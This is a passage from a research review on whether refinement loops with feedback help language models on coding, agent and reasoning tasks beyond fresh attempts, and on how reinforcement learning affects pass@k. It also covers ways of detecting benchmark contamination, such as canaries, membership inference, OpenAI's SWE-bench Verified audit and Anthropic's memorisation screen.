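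The placebo studies agree that the format of a retry can account for much of a loop's effect on a small model. The only clear gain over fresh attempts was in the newer Qwen model, which gained at least as much from shuffled feedback as from real feedback on the first set of problems. But the studies conflict on whether the feedback's content adds anything once the failed program is in the prompt. Verma found no detectable effect, whereas real test failures more than doubled the successes in İşcan's 290 pairs. The difference may come from the tasks, because İşcan kept only those that a model had failed eight times, or from İşcan's feedback, which listed up to six failed tests. The evidence for a content effect in models of this size is weak, given the results of *Form, Not Content?* and the reversal in the smaller sample.

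### Stronger models on short tasks

These studies provide little evidence about models that can diagnose their own errors. In *Seq@K*, Yen, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave much stronger models either five fresh attempts or five attempts in which the prompt included all earlier attempts and feedback on them. The coding problems came from MBPP Pro and HumanEval Pro, where each task requires a simple function and a harder one that builds on it. The figures are the percentages of problems solved within five attempts, averaged over three runs.

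| Benchmark | Model | Fresh attempts | Told only that the code failed | Shown failed tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.7 | 80.7 | 98.5 |
| MBPP Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 52.6 | 62.2 | 97.8 |
| MBPP Pro | DeepSeek V3.2 | 59.3 | 58.5 | 77.0 |
| MBPP Pro | Qwen3 Coder Flash | 45.2 | 48.1 | 67.4 |
| HumanEval Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 35.8 | 61.7 | 97.5 |
| HumanEval Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 25.0 | 33.3 | 89.2 |
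| HumanEval Pro | DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.2 | 37.5 | 57.5 |
| HumanEval Pro | Qwen3 Coder Flash | 32.5 | 32.5 | 45.8 |

Showing models the failed tests raised every score by at least 13 points over fresh attempts, the opposite of the pattern in small models. Showing the verdict alone, which resembles Verma's placebo, raised Sonnet 4.6's scores by 17 and 26 points but changed those of DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3 Coder Flash by at most 3.3 points. Qwen3 Coder Flash resubmitted its program unchanged in 48% of its revisions and DeepSeek V3.2 in 6%, while the other two models never did.

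As with Arimbur's MBPP results, some of the gain may come from information that the original prompt lacked. Each round showed the model up to two failed tests from the grading set, with their expected outputs. In 15 of the original 100 problems, the tests called a function whose name was not in the prompt. Yen and colleagues excluded those problems but warn that other defects may remain. A score of 36% after five fresh attempts is low for a model as strong as Sonnet 4.6 on short Python problems, which suggests that some prompts were still incomplete.

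The researchers used DKR, a set of tasks that require specialised instructions and knowledge, to isolate the value of knowing the grading criteria. In one task, the model acts as a strength-training coach who may advise only women of certain ages. No model solved more than 14% of DKR tasks in five fresh attempts, but Claude Opus 4.7 solved 50% with written feedback from a critic model that could see the grading criteria.

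Across five models, fresh attempts met 36.5% of the requirements that the first attempt had missed. Attempts given only a verdict met 34.4%, and those given feedback from a critic that could not see the criteria met 36.8%. When the critic could see the criteria, the figure was 73.8%. Yen and colleagues argue that this last condition resembles ordinary use, where people often know what is wrong with an answer and can explain it. These results give little reason to expect such gains from an agent working alone.

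### Longer tasks and agents that may not run code

*Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini on the 89 command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1, with five complete runs per task. With refinement, each run after the first began with a summary of the previous one. Without feedback on whether they had succeeded, the agents solved an average of 68.2% of tasks in a single run, 69.3% with refinement, and 72.3% when the model chose the best of five fresh runs.

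The pattern is similar in mathematics. *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that, on problems from the 2025 AIME mathematics competition, taking a majority vote over separate attempts beat answering repeatedly within one conversation. Within that conversation, asking the model to find problems with its previous answer worked less well than asking it to answer again.

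When refinement used real test results, it did better than fresh runs on Terminal-Bench. At least one of five runs succeeded (pass@5) on 87.1% of tasks with refinement and 82.0% with fresh runs, an average lead of four or five tasks. Refinement led for all three models. Wang and colleagues also report pass@1, on which refinement fell to 76.9% while fresh runs stayed at 82.0%. Fresh runs probably score the same on both measures because the best of the five had already been chosen using the tests, so pass@5 is the more even comparison. Using the failures to rewrite the harness for all tasks gave a pass@5 of only 79.0%.

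Even the fresh runs contained some refinement, because the agents could run commands and respond to the output. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *To Run or Not to Run*, removed much of that feedback. They took the first 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and the first 100 from SWE-bench Lite, a related set, and either let agents run tests and scripts freely or forbade it. Agents under the ban could still read files and revise their code. They made few attempts to run code despite the ban, and these rarely gave useful feedback because most of the software that the projects needed was missing.

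Running code made little difference to the scores. Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, using Sonnet 4.5, solved 63% of the Lite tasks under the ban and 64% without it. On the Verified tasks, it solved 64% under the ban and 67% without it. OpenAI's Codex, using GPT-5.2, solved 74% of the Lite tasks under the ban and 73% without it, and 73% of the Verified tasks under the ban and 75% without it. On average across the two agents, scores were 1.25 points lower under the ban. Claude Code also used 56% to 62% fewer tokens under the ban. When Lin and colleagues also blocked test commands in the software, Claude Code solved 63% of the Verified tasks, four points below its unrestricted score.

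These results don't prove that running code is useless. With only 100 tasks per comparison, Lin and colleagues could confirm that the two conditions were within five points of each other in just one of six cases. They also didn't test several fresh attempts, so the experiment measures what running code adds within one run, not what a loop adds over resampling.

The gap seems to be small mainly because the agents' own checks were weak. Among the tasks that Claude Code failed in both conditions and tried to check by running tests, its work passed at least one of those tests 81% of the time. For Codex, it was 100%. An agent that sees a passing test has little reason to keep revising, even if its work would fail the hidden tests. This also helps explain the much larger gains in *Seq@K*, where the feedback came from the grading tests.

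Recall could also shrink the gap, because an agent that remembers a fix has less need to run anything. Lin and colleagues found that Claude Code produced the same patch in both conditions on 24% of tasks and Codex on 1%, which counts against word-for-word copying as the main explanation. They also found almost no gap with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model whose training cutoff came before the release of SWE-bench Verified. That model could still have recalled fixes, because the benchmark consists of bugs that programmers had already fixed in public. It also solved at most 14% of tasks in either condition, which left little room for a difference. It did best when allowed about one test run, perhaps because longer test output filled the limited amount of text it could process.

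### When a correct answer is rare in any single attempt

The case for feedback is strongest where fresh attempts almost never succeed. Suppose a task has five parts, and the agent gets each part right with probability 0.2, independently of the others. One attempt gets everything right with probability 0.2⁵, or 0.00032, so at least one of ten fresh attempts succeeds about 0.3% of the time. If feedback identifies the correct parts and the agent keeps them, each part has ten chances, and the probability of solving the whole task rises to (1 − 0.8¹⁰)⁵, or about 57%. The same argument would apply to programming languages that a model barely knows, if error messages let it correct one mistake at a time.

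Yen and colleagues tested three models on ten tasks that required applying a system of rules. None of the models solved any of the tasks in five fresh attempts. With feedback, Opus 4.7 solved seven, GPT-5.2 six and Gemini 3 Flash three. The sample is tiny, and where there were several feedback settings, the researchers reported the best one for each model, which makes the gain look larger. Across 26 model-benchmark pairs, the gain from four more fresh attempts was almost uncorrelated with the gain from four rounds of feedback (−0.08, with a 95% interval from −0.47 to 0.31). In 11 of the 26, the extra fresh attempts added nothing. A model's pass@k curve is therefore a poor guide to what it could do with feedback.

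Real agents do not reliably keep the parts that are already right. Yen and colleagues used Claude Opus 5.5 to label 842 revisions. It labeled 22% as addressing none of the feedback and 44% as addressing all of it. Many of that 44% still failed because they broke a requirement that the previous attempt had met. In one task, GPT-5.2 reviewed a podcast against 18 requirements and reduced the number it missed from four to one over five attempts. The last revision fixed the one remaining failure and introduced another.

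Even when fresh attempts have low odds of success, feedback won't beat them if the model cannot use what it learns. İşcan's small models had failed eight times on each of the 290 pairs, yet feedback only matched fresh attempts. In further experiments on near misses, where the failed program already passed at least a third of the visible tests, real information did no better than a placebo. However, four fresh attempts solved 9% of the 290 pairs, so these were not extreme cases.

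When a model can reach a good answer by luck, allowing more attempts may reduce the advantage of feedback. In *Review, Refine, Repeat*, Chakraborty, Pourreza and colleagues (2025) asked Gemini 1.5 Flash to turn rough sketches into web pages and scored how closely the layouts matched. Their loop showed the model its best and worst pages so far. It beat the best of the same number of fresh attempts by 3.3 points with two pages per sketch, but by only 1.0 point with six. The lead also depended on how much the fresh attempts varied. When the researchers made the model's output less random, the best fresh attempt stopped improving after the second page, while the loop continued to improve.

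## Does a single answer from a reasoning model already contain refinement?

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out its working, often at great length, before it answers. As it works, it can try an approach, check the result, find a mistake and start again, so a single answer may follow several attempts at the problem.

### Drafting and checking in the reasoning text

The amount of hidden reasoning behind a single answer can vary widely. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) compares two models on one puzzle from ARC-AGI-1, a benchmark of grid puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few worked examples. Google's Gemini 3 Pro used 96 reasoning tokens, while Gemini 3 Deep Think, which reasons for longer, used 138,000, more than 1,400 times as many. A comparison that counted only attempts would treat the two runs as equal.

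Some of this text is recognisably refinement. In one sample, Claude Opus 4.5 found that its solution might break one of the puzzle's constraints and wrote, "I need to re-examine the box configuration and explore alternative arrangements". ARC puzzles suit this checking because the model can test a proposed rule on the worked examples in the prompt. But a long text doesn't prove the revisions were useful. Chollet and colleagues note that the longer reasoning modes use more tokens even on puzzles that don't need them. The puzzle in this sample needed no more than 96 tokens.

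Counting words such as "Wait" is no better as a measure of refinement. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared a small model, Qwen3-4B, before and after training on mathematics, using 120 AIME competition problems. The trained model wrote "Wait" about 5.7 times per answer, and the untrained one 0.3 times. Forcing the untrained model to write "Wait" at points chosen by a fixed rule lowered its success rate from 10.0% to 4.5%.

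The success rate was much higher, at 18.4%, when the trained model chose the next token wherever the two models' first choices differed. This affected only about 4% of tokens, but brought the success rate close to the trained model's 19.3%. In a sample of successful answers, three quarters of the substitutions that changed the text were ordinary content words. Zhang and colleagues suggest that training may sharpen a model's ability to detect when its reasoning has gone wrong, though they did not test this directly.

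### How training produces the behaviour

The usual method is reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. The model makes several attempts at each training problem, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the text of correct attempts more probable and that of incorrect ones less probable. In GRPO, a common version, each attempt's weight in training is

(r − mean of r) / (standard deviation of r),

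where r is 1 for a correct attempt and 0 for an incorrect one, and the mean and standard deviation are taken over all attempts at the same problem. If two of eight attempts are correct, each correct one gets a weight of 1.73 and each incorrect one −0.58. If all eight fail, every weight is 0 and the model learns nothing from the problem.

If attempts that include a check succeed more often, training makes checks more common without anyone having to label them. The signal is crude, however, because GRPO rewards the whole text of a successful answer, including any mistakes in it. For example, Yao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary*, found answers in which the model first wrote incorrect code and then corrected it.

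Other methods train the model on the refinement loop itself. In RLEF (2024), the model writes a program, sees test results and revises over a few rounds, and the reward depends on whether the final program passes. SCoRe (2024) trains a model to correct itself without test results by having it answer each problem twice. *Toward Executable Multi-framework Front-end Code Generation with Self-Correction* (2026) describes SCoRe as a response to two problems. The first is behaviour collapse, where the model learns to give its best answer first and then repeat it. The second is distribution shift, where corrections learned from one set of mistakes do not fit the mistakes the model now makes. SCoRe's first stage rewards better second answers while keeping the first answers close to those of the original model. Its second stage rewards both answers and adds a bonus for turning a wrong answer into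 a right one.

*MM-ReCoder* (2026) trains models to write code that reproduces a chart. After ordinary training on single answers, more than 80% of the model's second attempts repeated the first. To remedy this, the paper first trained the model on 7,000 two-step examples in which the second attempt was measurably better, then used reinforcement learning on second attempts that shared the same first attempt. Some of the repetition that Verma and others found in refinement loops may therefore come from training on single answers rather than from an inability to use feedback.

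*MURPHY* (2025) extends GRPO to several rounds of execution feedback and gives a failed program credit if its error message leads to a later success. *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models* (2026) replaces execution feedback with the model's own prediction of what its program will print, and the model repairs the code if the prediction looks wrong. Training starts with real output because the early predictions are unreliable. A model trained this way could run something close to the median example's test-and-repair loop within a single answer.

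### More problems solved, or the same problems more reliably?

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning lets a model solve new problems or only makes it more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally. They usually test this by comparing the trained model's pass@k with that of the base model it was trained from. If training only improves reliability, the base model should catch up when both get enough attempts.

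Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that models trained with reinforcement learning beat their base models on single attempts, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. This held across mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 percentage points ahead at 128 attempts. In one training run, the share of training problems solved on a single attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts fell.

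Training can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@256 because it concentrates the model's attempts on answers that already work. Suppose a base model solves problem A 30% of the time and problem B 1% of the time. Training raises A to 90% and lowers B to zero. Average pass@1 rises from 15.5% to 45%, but average pass@256 falls from 96% to 50%.

When k is large, a model can reach the right answer to a mathematics problem by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23% of the time. Guessing also favours the base model, whose answers are more varied. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of the 25 hardest problems it solved. The programming results followed the same trend and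 are stronger evidence, because a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by guesswork.

Newer work confirms that base models catch up, though not always that they pull ahead. Zhang and colleagues measured these percentages of AIME problems solved by Qwen3-4B:

| Attempts | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 10.3 | 20.8 | 31.0 | 43.3 | 61.6 |
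| After reinforcement learning | 19.8 | 29.6 | 39.4 | 51.9 | 61.4 |

In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), one attempt by a trained 1.5-billion-parameter model was almost as effective as four by the base model. The trained model's answers were about twice as long, so the four base attempts used roughly twice as many tokens, and they also needed a way to pick out the correct answer. The paper also examined 29 GSM8K problems that the model got right only after training. Given up to 64 attempts at each, the base model solved all 29, but these were easy cases, since it already succeeded on 23.5% of single attempts.

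#### Longer and broader training

One reply is that the training runs were too short. Yao and colleagues argue that training first strengthens solutions the model already tends to produce, which narrows what it can solve. They argue that once those solutions are close to certain, rarer and better ones can become more likely. Supporters of this view cite ProRL, which trained a model for thousands of steps and reported new abilities on puzzles where the base model did poorly.

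Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025, *BroRL*) continued training a ProRL model that had levelled off after 3,000 steps. Another 535 steps with the usual 16 attempts per problem raised its mathematics score only from 61.69 to 62.02. With 512 attempts per problem, 191 steps raised it to 63.03, and the programming score rose from 52.00 to 54.20. More attempts make training more likely to reward rare successes. If a model solves a problem once in 200 tries, 16 attempts include at least one success about 8% of the time, and 512 attempts about 92%. But small gains in average scores fit either side of the dispute, because greater reliability would produce them too.

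More training can also lower a model's success rate over many attempts. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the same mathematics problems for 20 passes. Between the fifth pass and the last, average pass@1 on two harder benchmarks rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Their explanation is that a model that solves a problem once in eight attempts is already almost certain to solve it within 256, so more training on that problem cannot raise pass@256 but can still make the model's answers less varied.

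Some problems that the base model had failed 256 times became solvable during training, but more became unsolvable. Chance could account for some of these changes, since a model that solves a problem 0.2% of the time will fail all 256 attempts about 60% of the time. Better evidence comes from an experiment that trained only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, which raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. A method based on this idea raised pass@256 on AIME 2025 from 53.3% to 63.3%, but that is only three more problems out of 30, and on the other three benchmarks the method was within half a point of the base model.

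#### Training that gives the model something to build on

The clearest case of a new ability comes from Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*. They based puzzles on an old game about sorting robots and wrote them in an invented programming notation that the model could not have seen before. A 4-billion-parameter model solved none of the puzzles in one family, even with 128 attempts at each. Ordinary reinforcement learning failed because it had no successes to reward. The researchers then gave partial credit for each test a program passed, and later switched to rewarding only complete solutions. For about 450 steps after the switch, fewer than 1% of attempts succeeded. Then performance rose suddenly, and the model eventually solved the whole family. However, it had trained on 742 puzzles of the same type, and the study's trained models remained weak on problems that needed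 a qualitatively different approach.

In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) added a teacher model's worked solutions to 20 problems before each round of reinforcement learning. Average pass@256 across five models rose by 9.8 percentage points over the base models, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. Much of the gain may come from the teacher, since Yue and colleagues had already found that training on a stronger model's solutions expands what a model can solve.

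An agent's budget includes both the number of attempts and the rounds of interaction allowed in each. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) propose pass@(k,T), the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds when each allows up to T rounds. For example, to find the nationality of a film's director by searching, an agent must first find the director's name. If each attempt allows only one search, more attempts can't make up for the missing second search.

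With 64 attempts and five rounds, an agent trained with reinforcement learning solved 81 of 100 such questions, and its base model solved 77. On mathematics without tools, both solved 84 of 100. Zhai and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning expands what agents can do on tasks with dependent steps. Their evidence is thin, because the trained agent solved only five questions that the base model missed, and missed one that the base model solved. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 22% of the time. The difference between reinforcement learning and imitation is clearer. An agent trained to copy expert solutions to the same training questions solved only 73. The reinforcement-trained agent solved nine questions that the imitation-trained agent missed, and missed one that it solved.

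The two sides may disagree less than they seem to. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning creates new solutions by improving steps the model can already perform. In the earlier example of a five-part task, a model that got each part right 20% of the time almost never solved the whole task in one attempt, but at 80% per part it would succeed 33% of the time. Training would only have made each part more reliable, yet the task would probably count as newly solvable on a benchmark that allows 256 attempts. On current evidence, ordinary training on mathematics mostly improves reliability, and new abilities appear when partial credit, a teacher or learnable steps help the model reach them. Nearly all of this evidence comes from models with 32 billion parameters or fewer, so the pattern may not hold for the strongest models of late 2026.

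### Setting a fair one-shot baseline

A one-shot score for a reasoning model is hard to interpret without its reasoning budget, the number of tokens the model may use before answering. A study should report both the limit and the average number of tokens used, since models differ in how much of the limit they use. If the limit is so low that it cuts runs off before they answer, as in GPT-6 Astra's pilot experiment for Epoch AI, the baseline understates what the model can do in one attempt, and a refinement loop could score higher simply by giving those runs more tokens.

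A matched budget should count reasoning tokens as well as attempts, because five revisions that each include long reasoning may use far more computation than five short fresh attempts. A useful comparison gives a revision loop, several fresh attempts and one longer answer the same total number of tokens.

A loop may add less to a model that already refines its work internally, because the model can fix some mistakes before anyone runs the code. For example, it might trace the first median function by hand and find that it fails on lists of even length, so a test of that case would give it no new information. But internal checking cannot reveal an undocumented requirement or the behaviour of an unfamiliar software library, so feedback on these should remain useful.

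Existing results do not show how large this effect is. In Zhang and Kothari's study, reasoning models gained more from repeated feedback than the other models did, and Chollet and colleagues report that an outside harness still improved the ARC scores of leading reasoning models. Neither result isolates internal refinement, which would require giving the same model different reasoning budgets and measuring how much the external loop adds at each.

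## How can one tell whether a model has seen a task before?

The most direct way to find out whether a model has seen a task is to search its training data. Developers of leading models keep that data private, so outsiders rely on indirect signs, such as the probabilities a model assigns to a text or its ability to supply details missing from the prompt.

### Searching the training data

Developers usually look for stretches of text that occur in both a benchmark and the training data. For GPT-3 (2020), OpenAI searched for shared runs of 13 words, and for GPT-4 (2023), for shared strings of 50 characters. These rules catch verbatim copies, but *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) points out that paraphrases, fragments of solutions, online discussions and synthetic data can remain after a developer has removed every exact copy.

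Spiesberger and colleagues measured how much these filters miss. They searched 1% of Olmo 3's early training data and all of its later training data for the passages closest in meaning to each benchmark problem. A Gemini model then judged whether learning to solve the task in a passage would be enough to solve the benchmark problem. By this standard, the data contained reworded duplicates of every MBPP problem and of 76% of the problems from CodeForces, a competitive programming site. The best published filter caught 6.5% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.3% of the MBPP ones, while all the filters together caught 10.9% and 0.6%. The MBPP result is partly due to how ordinary its exercises are.

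Missed duplicates can raise scores. Spiesberger and colleagues replaced 500 of 10,000 ordinary training examples with reworded versions of half of MuSR's problems. Each problem had four duplicates, which matched their estimate of the natural rate for an MBPP problem. Three models trained on this mixture scored 10 to 11 points higher on the other half of MuSR than the same models trained on clean data. However, the duplicates made up 5% of the mixture, which is probably far more than one benchmark's share of real training data.

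Exact copies of test items can also get into training data unnoticed. At least 49.5% of the test set of ZebraLogic, a logic-puzzle benchmark, appeared verbatim in Olmo 3's reinforcement learning data. The Olmo team has since fixed the error.

### Marker strings, published order and statistical tests

A marker string, or canary, is a unique random sequence that benchmark authors put in their files. Developers can discard any document that contains it, and outsiders can test whether a model completes the string from its first half. A model that does has almost certainly trained on a page containing it. The method fails when somebody reposts the tasks without the string or when a developer does not filter for it. It also gives little protection to benchmarks like SWE-bench, because the original projects contain the gold patches without any marker.

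Oren and colleagues proposed a test in 2023 that uses the order of a dataset. If the order is arbitrary, a model that has never seen the dataset should assign the published order no higher probability than a random shuffle. A tester computes the probability of the published order and of, say, 99 shuffles. If the published order has the highest probability, the chance of that happening without exposure is 1 in 100. The test requires access to the model's token probabilities, and it misses exposure if the developer shuffled or split the dataset before training. It can give a false positive if the order is predictable, for example because the tasks are sorted by date. It also can't show which individual tasks the model has seen, because it gives a single result for the whole dataset.

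Membership inference tests, most of them from before 2025, are meant to detect whether a model was trained on a particular text. The simplest assumes that a model assigns higher probabilities to text it has trained on. Others adjust for how repetitive the text is, use only its least probable tokens, or compare the result with another model's. All of them need token probabilities, which many commercial models do not provide.

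In *BenchChecker*, Wu, He and colleagues (2026) tried four such tests on models with known training data. They measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a test ranks a randomly chosen seen item above an unseen one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. For the code model StarCoder2 on SWE-bench Verified, the simplest test scored 0.47 on individual tasks and 0.77 on whole projects. A test that compares the model with another model scored 0.45 on tasks and 0.96 on projects. A single patch often contains too little text to leave a measurable trace. In one task, the fix only replaces the value `1` with the variable `right`, and the tests gave nearly the same result for the code before and after the change.

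Wu and colleagues developed an alternative that needs only the model's text output. To test for a project, they choose snippets of its code that lead up to a rare word, give the model everything before that word, and count a hit if the word appears in any of many responses. The snippets must recur within the project, since models memorise repeated text more readily, and the preceding code must give few clues to the missing word. If P₀ is the hit rate on unseen projects, the chance of at least k hits in n independent tries is

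p = Σ C(n, i) P₀ⁱ (1 − P₀)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = k to n.

With P₀ = 0.1, for example, six or more hits in 20 tries would occur by chance about 1% of the time. The full method also gives more weight to rarer and less predictable words. In one trial, including words that could be guessed from the context raised the false-alarm rate from zero to 32%.

Wu and colleagues count a task as seen if the model has seen the project and the last version in the project's public history before the model's training cutoff still contains the gold patch or equivalent code. This method reached an AUC of about 0.9 on the models with known training data. It misses fixes that the project had rewritten by the cutoff, as well as exposure through discussions of the bug.

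The text test indicated that the training data of every commercial model examined included all the projects in SWE-bench Verified. The verdict on each task therefore depends only on the project's history and the model's cutoff date. It shows that the model probably had access to the fix, but not that the model can recall it.

### Asking for what the prompt leaves out

Other methods test memory directly by withholding information the model would normally need. In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025) gave ten models only a project's name and a problem report, and asked which file contained the bug. For comparison, they used other SWE-bench tasks, mostly newer tasks from the same projects, and tasks from seven other popular projects. They also deleted functions from a file, asked models to rewrite them, and measured the percentage of five-token sequences that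 matched the real code.

| Source of tasks | o3 names the right file | Same, without reports that contain file paths or imports | Claude Opus 4's overlap with the deleted functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 76 | 70 | 34.9 |
| Other SWE-bench tasks | 69 | 63 | 28.7 |
| Newer tasks, same projects | 59 | 50 | 18.2 |
| Other popular projects | 55 | 47 | 13.9 |

The 55% for projects outside the benchmark suggests that a model can often infer the file from a report and general knowledge of a project, so the 76% alone is weak evidence of recall. The stronger evidence is the difference between the rows. Liang and colleagues attribute part of it to memory of particular tasks and part to overfitting to the benchmark's projects. But o3 did only slightly better on newer tasks from those projects than on tasks from other projects, which counts against overfitting. Some of the remaining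 difference may come from clearer problem reports, since human reviewers selected the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. It may also come from changes in the projects' files since the older tasks.

In a third test, models saw only the code just before each change and had to continue it. Claude Opus 4 reproduced at least one changed section exactly in 31.6% of SWE-bench Verified tasks, and o3-mini in 11.7%. Liang and colleagues report no control for this test, and a competent programmer could guess some one-line changes from the surrounding code. Chen, Yang and colleagues, whose probe revealed problem reports piece by piece, also have to separate recall from good guesses.

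### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

In OpenAI's audit of February 2026, GPT-5 had 15 turns per task to draw details out of GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 or Gemini 3 Flash Preview. It received the task's identifier, problem report, gold patch and tests, and could vary the general instructions, the question and the opening words of the tested model's reply. After each turn, a judge model rated how much new information about the task had appeared. In the strongest cases, another judge checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much, and OpenAI staff reviewed the published examples.

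Gemini's example is the most convincing of these, because the model gave both the old and the new version of a rule for valid usernames after being given almost no information. Claude Opus 4.5's is weaker, because the comment it quoted was in the project's code before the fix, so the model could have learned it from an ordinary copy of the project.

GPT-5.2 received a hint that a login function should not query the database when the username is missing. It named the right class and method and wrote the gold patch's new condition, which also covers a missing password. But it put the condition two lines too early, where it would reject users of any site that passes the login name under a different field name. OpenAI nonetheless calls this the exact gold patch.

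OpenAI concluded that all three models had seen some of the problems and solutions in training, but did not publish how many tasks showed strong evidence of this. It used the same method on SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark, and found rarer and milder signs of prior exposure.

The Django task whose tests require a parameter named `edit_only`, which the task doesn't ask for, gives better evidence that exposure affected a result. It was one of 31 tasks that GPT-5.2 solved even though they seemed almost impossible. The model's reasoning drew on knowledge of Django's later release notes, where the parameter appears, and without such knowledge it probably wouldn't have chosen that name. However, the model could have learned the name without seeing the benchmark or the gold patch, since removing every copy of SWE-bench from the training data would leave the release notes in place.

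OpenAI's separate finding about faulty tests comes from a review of 138 tasks that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in the tests or problem descriptions of 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required particular implementation details. For example, tests for the code-checking tool Pylint import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that does not appear in the problem description. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that was missing from the description, and the remaining 5.1% had other faults.

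Such faults lower scores by rejecting correct work, whereas contamination raises them. The 59.4% applies only to the audited tasks, and the audit concentrated on tasks that o3 often failed. The engineers found faults in about 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, or 16%, though the tasks they did not examine may also have faults. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a page on how the group runs the benchmark, labels it "Flawed" and cites an earlier estimate that 5% to 10% of tasks contain errors. Faulty tests can also expose recall, as in the Django case, because a model needs outside knowledge to pass them.

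### Comparing an agent's patch with the gold patch

Researchers can also look for recall in the agent's finished work. *SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026) compared successful patches with gold patches on code-reorganisation and test-writing tasks. It used Jaccard similarity, which is the number of added lines two patches share divided by the number of distinct added lines across both. On the reorganisation tasks, the average was 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.35 for GPT-5.4. On the test-writing tasks, it was between 0.08 and 0.11 for Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4.

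For patches of equal length, the higher averages mean that about a half to two thirds of the added lines match the gold patch, rather than the third to a half that Raghavendra and colleagues infer. If two patches each add 30 lines and share 20, they contain 40 different lines in total, so their similarity is 0.5 even though two thirds of each patch matches. Some overlap is expected because most of the reorganisation tasks specify the new code's interface. The averages are evidence against widespread copying, but they could hide a few copied patches, and Raghavendra and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison cannot rule out memorisation.

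Similarity to the gold patch can mislead in both directions, as Wu and colleagues explain. A model may produce the gold patch independently because the problem report points to it, or it may remember the idea behind the fix but write it differently. Long agent runs with many edits make the second case more likely.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (2026), the technical report published with the model, describes a screen for memorised solutions. A Claude model compares each patch with the gold patch and estimates the probability of memorisation. It looks for distinctive comments and for identical code where other solutions were possible, and is meant to ignore overlap that any competent programmer would produce. A separate rule flags long matching comments. If either check flags any attempt by any of the models compared, Anthropic removes that task for all of them and recalculates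 the scores.

At Anthropic's main setting, the screen removed 8% to 15% of the tasks in each of three versions of SWE-bench. Removing them reduced Mythos Preview's lead over Claude Opus 4.6 by at most 3.5 percentage points. On the full SWE-bench Verified, which Anthropic used for its headline scores, the lead was 13.1 points (93.9% against 80.8%). Anthropic concludes that memorisation does not explain the improvement, but acknowledges that the pattern is consistent with Mythos Preview having memorised some harder tasks that the older models could not solve. The screen would also miss a remembered fix that the model had rewritten.

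### Whether the score depended on exposure

Clear signs that a model remembers a solution do not show that it needed that memory to solve the task. In one case that Anthropic describes, Mythos Preview worked out, built and tested its own solution, then seemed to recall the gold patch and reproduced its exact helper functions. Its own solution might also have passed. Having seen a fix does not always help, either. Wu and colleagues found 30 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that all ten leading submissions failed, even though the fixes counted as seen. In 16 of them, the main problem was finding the faulty code. One Django task needed a one-line change to a function that returns a time zone's name, but the agent edited a different function in the database code.

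Removing seen tasks and recalculating the score does not isolate the effect of exposure, because the remaining tasks may differ in other ways. When Wu and colleagues did this, the best Claude 4 submission fell from 76.8% on all 500 tasks to 70.1% on the 174 that counted as unseen. But the unseen tasks were also harder, with 14% of them needing one to four hours of a programmer's time, compared with 8% of the full set. Reweighting the unseen tasks to match the full set's mix of difficulty raises their score to about 74%, so the harder mix accounts for more than half of the drop.

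Wu and colleagues also stress that every leading submission lost more than 20% of its success rate on the one-to-four-hour tasks. But only 25 unseen tasks are that long, and the same Claude submission solved 6 of them, about two fewer than expected from its success rate on the full set.

A failed probe is weak evidence that a model has not seen a task. A probe that prompts the model only once would often miss the passage that Hayes and colleagues could extract in about one try in six. Suppose that the training data contains the fixes for 80% of tasks, and that a probe extracts 30% of those fixes and has no false positives. After a failed probe, the chance that the data contains the fix falls only from 80% to 74%.

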